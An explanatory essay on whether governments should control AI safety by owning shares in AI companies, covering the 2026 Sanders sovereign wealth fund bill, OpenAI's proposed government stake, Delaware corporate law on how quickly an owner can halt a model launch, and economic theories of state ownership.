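# Government ownership as a means of AI safety control: speed and flexibility against procedural legitimacy

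## What does it mean to control AI safety through ownership?

A government controls AI safety through ownership when it acquires shares in an AI company and uses the rights that come with them, such as board seats or special vetoes, to direct the company's conduct. Governments usually control dangerous products through regulation, in which a legislature passes a statute, an agency applies it to every company in the field, and courts hear the complaints. States have long used ownership to control companies in oil, banking and railways. In 2026 American politicians began to propose it for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, partly to share out the profits and partly to have a say in how those companies behave.

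Government ownership is attractive for safety because it is fast and flexible, since an owner can react to a danger that no rule covers. The objection is that an owner can also skip the steps that make people accept public power, such as explaining a decision and defending it in court.

In late June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release the model without prior approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Suppose officials believe a model like this one would help amateurs make a biological weapon, and the launch is nine days away.

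A regulator would need a statute to enforce. If Congress had given an agency power over model releases, the agency could issue an emergency order that takes effect immediately, with any hearing held afterwards. The order would identify the model and the legal authority for the decision, and OpenAI could ask a court to strike it down. To make a lasting rule for all such models, the agency would normally use notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers the important ones and issues a final rule that courts can review.

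As a shareholder, the government would start from the company's charter. Its representative on the board would ask for the test results and call a vote on postponing the launch. If the board voted against postponement, the government could threaten to vote against the other directors at the next election. If it held a golden share (a special share, often worth little or nothing, whose holder can veto specified company decisions), it might refuse consent to the launch. How well any of this works depends on the size of the stake and on the company's own documents. If it worked, outsiders might see only that the company had moved its launch date.

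Lutnick's reported warning fits neither description. It was informal pressure: influence by request, phone call or threat, without a formal legal act.

The postponement is a safety hold, a decision to delay, restrict or withdraw an AI model because it may be dangerous. Regulators, owners and companies can all impose one. An ownership act is any use of an owner's rights: a vote, a veto, an instruction, the appointment or removal of a director, or the threat of one of these. Threats count because a director who knows how the largest shareholder will vote may well give way before the vote.

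Four elements give a decision procedural legitimacy, which is acceptability based on how officials made the decision rather than on whether the result is good. Notice means telling affected people about a decision in time for them to respond. Reasons are a stated explanation that others can check against the evidence. Participation is a chance for affected people to put facts and arguments to the decision-maker. In the GPT-5.6 example, these people would include OpenAI, the businesses that had planned around the model, and the people it might harm. Review is examination by a court or other independent body that can set the decision aside. A hold on a dangerous model can be correct and still lack procedural legitimacy. Regulators don't always provide all four elements in advance, since an emergency order postpones some of them.

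### The Sanders bill

The most far-reaching ownership proposal is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, like the ones Norway and Alaska built from oil money. A few weeks before introducing the bill, Sanders argued in the New York Times, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that voting shares and equal board representation would let the federal government block harmful decisions.

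The text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* imposes an excise tax, which a company pays by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury holds 50 percent of its equity. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, reducing an investor's 10 percent stake to 5 percent. The Treasury must receive half of each class of shares, including any special class with extra votes, which founders of technology companies often use to keep control. Whenever the company later issues stock, including stock for its employees, it owes the Treasury a matching amount. With half the votes, the Treasury could block any resolution that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

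The tax would fall on any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. The bill would therefore reach chip designers and data-center operators that release no models. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling models whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations. A company that mixes AI with other business would have 90 days to separate the two, and the government would take its half of the AI part. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5 percent annual payout would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

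A new body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast the votes. The president would appoint its seven members from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The summary that accompanied the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, lists one seat for "AI safety expertise", but the bill sets a looser requirement of demonstrated experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems. An engineer who had spent her career making models faster would qualify if she had left the industry at least two years earlier. Another seat goes to a representative of public safety or national security interests.

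The commissioners must pursue five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The mandate does not rank these goals, so a commissioner who wants to delay a model for safety and a colleague who worries that the delay will hurt the company's solvency can both cite it.

The commission would choose representatives and use its votes to elect as many of them to company boards as the shares allow, which is vaguer than the equal representation Sanders had promised in the Times. A director of an American company ordinarily owes it loyalty and may not sacrifice its interests to an outside cause. Under the bill, the fund's directors could advance the five goals even where that conflicts with the financial interests of the company or its other shareholders. Nobody could hold them liable for doing so or challenge a board decision on the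 ground that it advanced the goals. The immunity would not protect a director who took a bribe, but it would rule out the most obvious lawsuit against a safety hold, in which an investor claims that the delay cost money.

One clause could hinder the most important holds. It bars the commission from using its rights in competing companies in any manner that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has that effect. Sanders presumably meant to stop the government from running a cartel. But the timing of a launch is competitive conduct, so on a plain reading the clause would also make it risky for the commission to hold back the same dangerous capability at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once.

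The bill does not require the commission to give notice before it votes, state its reasons, or hear from the company or anyone else. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, might impose some of these requirements, but that depends on whether a shareholder's vote counts as agency action. The bill does require the commission to publish a complete record of its votes at least once a quarter, showing each matter and how it voted.

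Even this record would leave out a lot, because managers or the board usually decide whether to launch a product, not shareholders. The bill provides only an annual report on boardroom activity, which may omit material nonpublic information. That provision also seems to be misdrafted. It requires the report to cover the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but another clause bars anyone who serves on such a board from being a commissioner, so taken literally, the report would cover nobody. The drafters probably meant the representatives, and a one-word amendment would fix the error. As the text stands, a government director could stop a model launch and the public would have no right to learn of it.

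Most of the safeguards in Sanders's bill concern who the commissioners are, and very few govern how they decide. The bill requires party balance and Senate confirmation, bans commissioners from holding AI stocks, and bars them from industry jobs for five years after they leave. How they would decide may stay a theoretical question for now, since Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) rated the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

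### OpenAI's 5 percent, the administration and Anthropic

OpenAI has offered something much smaller. According to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, Altman first raised the idea of a government stake with President Trump in early 2025, and the talks centered on companies voluntarily giving up shares so that the returns could pay for something like a household dividend. On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that the proposed stake was 5 percent of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a fund modeled on Alaska's, but none of the others had agreed to do so.

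Most reactions were unenthusiastic. Investors told Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* that the offer looked like a public-relations stunt, and one who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favor with the administration. The timing made that reading more plausible, since OpenAI was waiting for official permission to release its strongest models widely. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suspected a financial motive, arguing in a podcast with Patterson, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, that a government stake would signal to the market before a share listing that Washington would steer contracts to OpenAI. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, dismissed small stakes as "tip money" and told NOTUS that the companies should give up half.

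The administration was interested in a public stake but had not settled on its form. Trump said that one "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to go into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic, as was David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who warned against government equity in AI companies in a post that Fortune (2026) covered. Axios reported that a deal with the AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress, whereas the government had taken its 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants under an existing statute. Public reporting on the offer dwindles in August 2026, with no agreement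 announced.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, leans towards taxes. In a June 2026 post, summarized in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to tax AI companies and fund a basic income with the money. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats new tax revenue as necessary if AI causes unprecedented unemployment, and lists sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing among the ways to distribute the gains. Sanders cites Anthropic in the findings of his bill as an industry supporter of a wealth fund, which overstates the company's commitment. Anthropic had listed such funds among ideas for the most disruptive economic scenarios and cautioned that the proposals were not necessarily its own positions. In early July a source told Freifeld and Alper, of Reuters, that Anthropic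 and the administration had not discussed a government stake.

### Sharing the money and steering the company

These proposals concern two questions, who should get the money from AI and who should decide what AI companies do. The two are easy to confuse because both involve shares. Amodei's tax concerns only the money. OpenAI's 5 percent proposal is also mainly about money, and nobody has settled whether the shares would carry votes. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation keeps legal control of the business with a 26 percent stake, so a new government holding would have to accommodate the foundation's existing rights.

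The size of the stake does not reliably show which question a proposal answers. Bannon wants as large a share as Sanders does, but he would distribute it to citizens, and half a company spread over hundreds of millions of people gives no official a vote. The same may be true of Bessent's plan, depending on who votes the shares in the children's accounts. A much smaller holding in Lutnick's sovereign fund, or a golden share with no economic value, could give one official some control. A proposal is about control if it gives a public body votes, seats or vetoes and instructs that body to use them on the company's conduct. Of the 2026 proposals described here, only the Sanders bill clearly does this, so only that bill fully raises the dispute about speed and procedure.

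A stake meant purely for income can still affect safety, because it gives the government a financial interest in launches it might want to stop. For this reason, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objected in NOTUS to the government being both shareholder and regulator. This objection is about motive, so it would remain even if officials followed procedure perfectly.

### The two positions

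The case for control through ownership is that nobody can write rules today for what next year's models will do, and Congress is slow to write any rules. An owner with votes and board seats can act without them. Its directors can see test results before a launch, stop one model while allowing another, and change course a week later if they were wrong. Unlike a founder whose shares carry extra votes, they also answer indirectly to elected officials. Sanders, the leading advocate, argues mainly from this accountability. He said when he introduced the bill that he wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and he wants to take the decisions out of the hands of a few billionaires. The claims about speed and technical knowledge extend his case, based on what votes and board seats allow an owner to do.

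The case against control through ownership is that a government which holds back a product is using public power, whichever legal instrument it uses, so the people affected should be told of the decision and its grounds and be able to respond and appeal. A closed boardroom gives outsiders none of these protections, and an administration that can quietly stop a dangerous model could also stop one that embarrasses it. Parts of this argument appear in the 2026 debate. Rebecca Patterson and Mallaby come closest to it when they discuss Washington's growing number of corporate stakes, about 30 announced deals worth $26.7 billion. Patterson complained that no single person or department is accountable for them and asked for an audit trail and oversight by Congress, while Mallaby raised the risk of deals that favor the president's friends. Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence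 Association, told Semafor that the industry needs guardrails and federal legislation more than it needs government money. Altman, despite his interest in a government stake, wrote in the Financial Times that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", as quoted by Axios.

Free-market critics oppose the Sanders bill on other grounds. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* predicts that putting government in the boardroom would distort incentives and slow innovation, and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute similarly complained to NOTUS about officials picking preferred companies. Published reasons and a right of appeal might well satisfy Patterson, but they would do little to change these critics' minds.

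## How quickly can a government owner stop or change a company's decision?

Shareholders do not normally have the right to decide what a company sells. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law determines who makes their decisions. Anthropic is one of them, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), which registered its shares for sale. Section 141 of the state's corporation statute, in Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, puts a company's "business and affairs" under its board. Shareholders elect the directors, can usually remove them, and vote on a few major matters such as mergers. Even if holders of 90 percent of the votes passed a resolution to postpone a model launch, the board could treat it as advice and launch anyway. One reason for this division is that directors owe duties to the company and all its shareholders, while shareholders are mostly free to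 vote in their own interests.

A company's charter can change this, because Section 141 lets the charter give board powers to someone else. A charter could therefore forbid the release of certain models without the Treasury's written consent. Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets a company create shares with full, limited or no votes and with special rights attached, which is the legal basis for both non-voting stakes and golden shares.

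Since August 2024, a Delaware company has also been able to grant a veto by contract, under section 122(18) of the Delaware Code (*Powers*). The legislature added this section less than six months after a Delaware court struck down many such promises in a shareholder agreement, according to Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*. The board can sign a veto contract without asking the shareholders, but a court will not enforce a term that contradicts the company's charter.

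### How fast boards and shareholders can act

A board can act within hours. Directors may meet by telephone, a majority of them is normally a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. They can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. Section 141 sets no notice period for board meetings, but bylaws usually do, and one day is common.

Shareholder meetings take longer. Under Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, only the board or someone authorized by the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting, and shareholders must have at least 10 days' notice. Action by written consent, which the same chapter allows, is much faster. Shareholders with enough votes to pass a resolution sign it and deliver it to the company without a meeting or prior notice, and the other shareholders are told promptly afterwards. A company's charter can forbid this,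 as many listed companies' charters do.

By either route, a majority can normally remove directors without giving a cause, with two important exceptions. If a company staggers its board, electing a third of the directors each year, shareholders can remove a director only for cause unless the charter says otherwise. And if a special class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

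Listed companies must also follow federal securities rules, one of which seems to remove most of the speed of written consent. Rule 14c-2, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the company to send shareholders an information statement at least 20 calendar days before the earliest date the action may be taken.

In 2018 the broadcaster CBS fought its controlling owner, National Amusements, which held about 80 percent of the votes and had proposed that CBS consider merging with Viacom, another company it controlled. Lewkow, Tiger and Ho (2018), whose law firm represented National Amusements, give the owner's side in *Lessons From the CBS-NAI Dispute*. On Sunday, May 13, a committee of independent directors called a board meeting for Thursday to issue new voting shares, which would cut the owner's voting power to about 20 percent. The committee also went to court to stop the owner from interfering.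 On Wednesday National Amusements signed a written consent changing the bylaws so that any dividend, including the new shares, would need the approval of 90 percent of the directors. Three of the fourteen directors had ties to the owner, enough to block the new shares. CBS learned of the change when the signed papers arrived.

The court declined to restrain the owner, but the board still approved the new shares on Thursday, subject to the court's later approval. CBS then argued that the new bylaws could not take effect for 20 days. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies at the federal level, replied that it was "unable to agree". The two sides settled in September, almost four months after the owner had acted.

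The SEC staff has since answered the question in general terms, in an entry added in January 2026 to *Proxy Rules and Schedules 14A/14C* (2018), its running list of interpretations. State law and the company's own documents determine when a written consent takes effect, and missing the 20-day deadline does not undo the action. If a dissident shareholder gathered the consents without the company's knowledge, the staff will not object to a late statement, provided the company sends it as soon as practicable. A company that takes part in the action must still give its shareholders 20 days' notice, so an owner can act faster without the company's knowledge than with its help.

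The other federal deadline falls after the event, so it doesn't delay the decision. According to *How to Read an 8-K*, a guide from the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, companies must report most major events within four business days. Reportable events include a change of control, the appointment of a director and an amendment to the bylaws. No item in the guide specifically covers postponing a product, although a company may report a postponement voluntarily.

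### Five ownership positions

The table assumes an ordinary Delaware company whose charter allows written consent and whose shareholders elect the whole board every year. It also assumes that the government already holds its rights. Acquiring them could take far longer than using them, especially if Congress has to legislate first.

| Government's position | What it can do alone | What it needs from others | Shortest realistic time to stop a launch |
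|---|---|---|---|
| Small non-voting stake | Request certain records | A decision by the board or managers | No formal route |
| Passive stake of about 10 percent, voting with the board | Vote freely on a few excepted matters | A decision by the board or managers | No formal route |
| Golden share that covers launches | Refuse consent | A court order if the company defies the veto | Hours, or several days with a lawsuit |
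| Half the votes and half the board | Block decisions that need a majority | One more director or one more share to order a hold | Hours if the launch needs board approval, otherwise a day or two with an ally |
| Majority of the votes | Replace the board | The votes of its new directors | Hours if its directors already control the board, otherwise about a day |

The government has held non-voting stakes before. Strada's *The Shareholder President* lists $20 billion of non-voting preferred stock in Bank of America among the rescues of 2008 and 2009. The holder of such a stake can ask for the company's books and records, and can go to court if the company has not replied within five business days. These records are mainly board minutes and papers, so safety tests that never reached the board would usually not be included. The request must also serve the holder's interest as a shareholder, so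 a fear of biological weapons might not qualify unless the government's lawyers presented it as a threat to the company's value.

The best-documented passive stake is in Intel. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes an agreement of August 22, 2025 to issue the Commerce Department up to 433.3 million shares in return for about $8.9 billion from federal chip programs. Intel announced that the stake, which came to 9.9 percent, carried no board seat and no governance or information rights. Commerce must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any others. It may vote as it likes on actions that would breach the agreement, hamper Intel's ability to carry it out, or materially harm Intel's relationship with the government. These exceptions apply only to matters put to a shareholder vote, which do not include product launches.

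If anything, the government's stake strengthened Intel's management. The government now casts about a tenth of the votes in support of the board on most questions, and the company warned investors that this would reduce other shareholders' influence. Commerce also gave up some control, because the agreement released Intel, as far as the law allowed, from most of its obligations under its earlier grant contract.

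A passive owner may still have influence. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that questions remain about the Commerce Department's influence over Intel despite the passive terms of its stake. Intel mentioned the government's "substantial additional powers" over the laws and regulations that affect the company. But the government had those powers before it owned any shares, so they are weak evidence of what ownership adds.

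A golden share lets a government block a decision without acting, because the company cannot proceed without its consent. The US government accepted a golden share in US Steel in 2025. How much the government can block depends on which decisions the share covers. AI companies often release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected customers and then to everyone. A veto over "public release" would leave the company free to use a dangerous model internally or sell it quietly to a few large clients. The holder also cannot order more tests or withdraw a model already on sale, unless the share covers those decisions too. It can, however, consent on condition that the company fixes a particular problem.

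A government with half the votes and half the board seats can block decisions, but this stops a launch only if the launch still needs approval. Managers usually launch products under authority the board has already delegated, so postponing a launch requires a majority vote of the board. If the directors split evenly, the motion fails and the launch goes ahead. If company policy requires the board to approve each major model, the same split keeps the model off the market. If a long deadlock threatened irreparable injury to the business, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, could appoint a custodian. The custodian, an outsider appointed to keep the business going rather than for expertise in AI, might then decide on the launch.

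An owner with exactly half the votes needs only one more vote for a majority. In a listed company with thousands of shareholders, a friendly pension fund could provide that vote in an afternoon. Lewkow and colleagues point out that federal rules let a shareholder approach up to ten others without meeting some of the usual proxy requirements. At an ordinary company, the 50 percent stake in the Sanders bill would therefore be much closer to full control than it looks.

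A majority owner can do all this without an ally. If its directors already control the board, they can order the hold in a telephone meeting. Otherwise the owner can sign a consent that replaces every director, and the new board can order the hold. It could also copy National Amusements and change the bylaws, for example to require 90 percent of the directors to approve any major model. One sympathetic director on a board of eight could then stop a launch, if launches had to come to the board.

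Less favorable governing documents would slow the majority owner considerably. If shareholders could not act by written consent, the owner would have to wait at least 10 days for a meeting, and it might have no right to call one. With a staggered board, it might need two annual elections to win most of the seats.

### Existing control at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike at an ordinary company, owning most of the shares does not necessarily bring control of the board. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring left its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, with the sole right to appoint the operating company's directors and to remove them at any time. A government that acquired 60 percent of the ordinary shares would therefore have no say over who sat on the board.

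The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards at OpenAI, including halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. Delaware's attorney general secured this power for the committee before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring. The government has no seat on the committee, and a few seats would do more to help it intervene quickly than a tenth of the company's shares would.

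Anthropic divides control between its shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in October, shortly before the company listed its shares. Common shareholders elected two of the seven directors, preferred shareholders elected one, and the Trust elected four, although one of its seats was vacant. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as independent and designed to insulate its trustees from any financial interest in the company. The Trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which other shareholders could not convert into ordinary shares without the Trust's consent. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also broke tied board votes, so winning half the seats would not have given an outsider control of the board.

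The November 2026 listing gave the founders a second layer of control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing created five classes of common stock and put only one on sale. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that Amodei and six others would hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single Class F share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that this majority covers general shareholder matters, while the Trust elects most of the directors. Even if the government bought every publicly traded share in the company, those seven people could outvote it on general matters, and it could not control the board seats the Trust fills.

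Anthropic's structure does let its existing directors delay a model, because it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that Anthropic was set to become the most valuable company with that status. But the discretion to delay a model belongs to the directors whom the Trust and the other shareholders choose.

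Owning half or even most of the ordinary shares would therefore give the government little control at either company. The Sanders bill would address this by requiring half of every class of shares. At Anthropic, that would apparently mean one new Class T share and one new Class F share, and votes in either class could tie. A contract giving the government a veto would be simpler and would leave the Foundation and the Trust in place, but the companies would have to agree to it unless Congress forced them to.

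### A launch in 72 hours

Suppose an ordinary listed company with eight directors plans to launch a model at noon on Friday. At noon on Tuesday the government learns that the model gives usable help with making a pathogen.

Neither the non-voting shareholder nor the passive shareholder can stop the launch. The non-voting shareholder can ask for the board papers, but the company has until the following Tuesday to reply. The passive shareholder could not get a shareholder vote before Friday of the next week, even if the company called a meeting at once, and would then have to vote as the board recommended. Officials could phone the chief executive and warn against the launch, as Lutnick reportedly did with OpenAI, but they would not need shares to do that.

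A government with a golden share that covers launches sends its veto on Tuesday afternoon. If the company accepts it, the launch is stopped the same day. If the company claims that the veto does not apply, the government must ask a court for a temporary order. In the CBS case, the court ruled within four days of the directors' decision to sue. Here it would have less than three, so a vague veto could easily fail. A clear veto would probably never reach court, because few boards would want to explain why they had ignored it.

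The government with half the votes has four of the eight directors, who call a telephone meeting for Wednesday. The board splits four to four on postponing the launch, so the launch stays on schedule. On Thursday morning a pension fund agrees to sign a written consent with the government, and together they remove the other four directors. The Delaware Code lets the remaining four fill the empty seats even though they are too few for a quorum, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. The full board meets on Thursday evening and postpones the launch less than a day before it was due. If the launch had needed board approval, Wednesday's tie would have stopped it.

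The majority owner has no directors of its own when it delivers its consent to a change of directors on Tuesday evening. The new directors meet by telephone on Wednesday morning and postpone the launch. The company has until the following Monday to report the change of directors, so the public may see the launch date pass before learning who now runs the board.

Replacing a board to stop one product is drastic, and the old directors can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who holds office. A new board also needs the staff to cooperate. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was on his way back. The golden share is the best of the five for a quick hold because it leaves the people who run the company in place.

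### Flexibility

An owner can also write terms for one company that would make little sense as a general rule. Section 122(18) allows a company to promise almost any lawful action or restraint, and to make specified actions depend on a shareholder's consent. A contract could require the company to give two weeks' warning before launching any model above a certain size, and to get the owner's consent only if the model failed an agreed biology test. A developer with different products could have different terms. If the biology test became obsolete, the two sides could sign an amendment replacing it, and no agency would have to publish a draft or answer comments.

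The Intel agreement shows how specific such terms can be. If Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the Commerce Department may buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. The option lasts five years. Intel may still sell the foundry, but the option could make the sale expensive for its other shareholders. An AI contract could impose a similar penalty for launching a model without agreed tests. That would deter some launches without officials having to decide each case, though a company expecting huge profits from a new model might accept the penalty.

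The company has to agree to any change in such a contract, whereas a regulator can tighten a rule over the company's objections. Commerce can amend the Intel agreement by itself only to comply with later changes in federal law, so it might need Congress to act before it could impose a new demand. Changing a veto in the charter is harder still, because it takes a board resolution and then normally a shareholder vote. An owner has the most flexibility when its directors control the board. Meeting by telephone, they could stop a launch on Monday, allow a limited trial on Wednesday and lift the hold on Friday.

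### Reach

These powers apply only to the companies in which the government holds them. Blocking a release at one developer delays a dangerous capability only until the nearest rival releases something similar. To keep that capability off the market at five developers, the government would need rights in all five, under five different sets of company documents. Google develops its models inside Alphabet, a much larger group, so a veto there would have to name the model business specifically. A statute can cover the whole industry, including companies founded later.

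The US government would have a harder time controlling foreign developers through ownership. Congress can require an American company to issue shares to the Treasury, but it has no comparable power over a Chinese company with no American business. The government might buy some shares on the open market, but foreign law and the existing owners would determine what rights came with them.

The decision to publish a model is the hardest to reverse. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. A government with complete control of the developer could take down the official copy and stop the next version, but it could not recall the copies on other people's computers. The owner therefore has to act before publication, and a veto that covers only paid services would not apply to the decision to release the weights.

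## Would a government owner be well informed and willing to intervene?

A government owner that can stop a launch in a day still has to know that the model is dangerous and be willing to stop it. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether governments learn more about companies by owning them, and whether they use that knowledge well. Their arguments were mostly about telephone companies, power stations and prisons, where companies hide their running costs. Not all of these arguments apply to an AI company, whose most important secret is what its product can do.

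### Why ownership might matter

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract can cover everything. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention another run, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether to do it. Grossman and Hart call the power to decide whatever the contract leaves out a residual right of control.

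Suppose a government's contract with an AI developer requires a biology test and a hacking test before every launch. A new model passes both, but the company's staff notice that it talks sick users out of seeing a doctor. The contract doesn't cover this, so the people who control the company decide whether to launch. A golden share that lists specific decisions leaves the same gap. The board of a Delaware company normally holds these residual rights, so a government has them only if it controls the board. Grossman and Hart equate ownership with control, so a 5 percent stake without votes would not count as ownership in their sense.

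Residual rights also have a drawback, which is that an owner cannot credibly promise to intervene only when intervention would help, because these rights cover the decisions that nobody could describe in advance. In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers sign a contract and then make investments that the contract cannot specify. Later, the owner of each firm has the right to decide what it does, and the two sides bargain. Since both know the same facts and bargaining is free, they reach the efficient decision whoever owns the firms. But ownership affects how they divide the gains, and a manager who expects a small share invests less. Suppose a developer could spend $100 million on a testing system worth $160 million to the developer and the government together. If the developer expects to keep only half the value, it would get back $80 million, so it doesn't build the system. A government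 that took control to make AI safer could lose some safety work this way.

David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1987 that government ownership makes intervention easier. As Perotti (2003) summarizes their argument in *State Ownership*, a government often cannot say exactly what it wants from a company, especially in an unfamiliar activity, and it may change its mind as it learns. If the company is private, each change means reopening a contract, which takes time and lets the company ask for something in return. A government that controls the company can issue a new instruction. Ownership is therefore most useful where the government expects to intervene often and cannot predict how, which is a fair description of AI safety.

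Sappington and Stiglitz also showed that under ideal conditions a government would not need to own anything. *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization* (Schmidt, 1995) describes their scheme, in which the government auctions the right to run a company and then pays the winner exactly what its output is worth to society. For an AI company, the government would subtract the harm each model caused from the payment, so the owner would hold back dangerous models out of self-interest. But the contract would have to state the social value of every future model in every possible situation. Nobody can write such a contract, so there is still an argument for government ownership.

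### Whether an owner learns more

Carl Shapiro and Robert Willig argued in 1990 that a government knows more about a company it owns than about one it only regulates. Schmidt made a similar argument that year, explaining that an owner has privileged access to the company's accounting system. The owner can also choose how to value machinery or price sales between divisions, which affects the figures outsiders see. A regulator without this access has to offer a private company extra profit to get it to reveal its true costs.

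Shapiro and Willig argued that more information can do harm when the official who runs the system has a private agenda. An official who knows less about a company finds it harder to pursue that agenda, so the people who design the system, such as a parliament, may prefer to leave the company in private hands if they distrust their officials. An official with a full view of an AI company's launch plans could spot a real danger early, but could also more easily find a plausible safety reason to delay a politically awkward product.

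Grossman and Hart made the opposite assumption about information. In their model, any audit an owner can order is also possible when the company is independent, though they allowed in a footnote that the right to audit might sometimes come only with ownership. For AI, much depends on whether a government can list in advance what it needs to see. It can easily list test scores, but it would struggle to list the internal message in which an engineer says the test was badly designed. An owner with control can ask for such messages without having anticipated them.

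Schmidt gave another reason a government might prefer not to know a company's costs. In his model, a manager makes an effort *e* to cut future costs, which succeeds with probability *q(e)*. If it succeeds, a private owner-manager keeps an extra profit *R*, because the government cannot tell that costs are low. The expected gain is *q(e)R − e*, so some effort is worthwhile. In a state company, the government sees the costs and pays a fixed wage, so *R* is zero and the manager makes no effort. A drawback of private ownership is that the company produces too little when its costs turn out high.

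A version of this problem could affect AI safety. A developer might neglect safety work and reach its launch date with a model that fails a test. An owner who knows exactly what the repair would cost may find it sensible to pay, and a developer that expects this has less reason to get the model right the first time. Quartz reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised a related concern that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to rescue the company if things went wrong.

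### Cheap intervention and political interference

Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny saw the ease of intervention as the main defect of state ownership. In their article *A Theory of Privatisation* (1996), politicians want something inefficient from a company, such as more jobs than it needs. If the state owns the company, they can make it employ the extra workers, and the resulting fall in profits attracts little attention. If the company is private, they must subsidise it to keep those workers. Subsidies are harder to defend in public, so the politicians ask for less, and the company becomes more efficient.

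Sappington and Stiglitz would agree with Boycko and his colleagues that ownership makes intervention easier, but they disagree about how a government is likely to use that power. A government that controls an AI company could stop a model that helps people make pathogens. It could just as easily tell the company to make its chatbot avoid discussing a scandal before an election, without offering a subsidy in return.

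Private ownership protects against this only if private companies are hard to influence, and AI companies may not be. The administration got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 without owning any shares in it. If informal pressure already works this well, government ownership may add less political danger than Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny's theory implies, and also less safety.

### What people inside an AI company can see

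The theory treats the owner as one person who sees everything. In practice, a government would depend on particular people with particular rights.

| Position | What the person can see | What the person may miss | Who can learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Public filings and, on request, certain board papers | Tests that never reached the board | The public for filings; few others for the board papers |
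| Director | Board papers and, on request, most company records | Problems that managers don't mention | Usually the shareholder the director represents |
| Government inspector | Whatever the statute covers, often including staff and premises | Subjects outside the statute | The agency, and the public if the law allows |
| Embedded assessor (an outside specialist working inside the company by agreement) | Systems, records and staff within an agreed scope | Subjects outside the agreement | Whoever the agreement allows |

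A director can learn much more about a company than a shareholder can. Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets directors examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. If the company refuses, it must prove that the purpose is improper. A director can also question the head of safety in person and ask what the staff disagree about.

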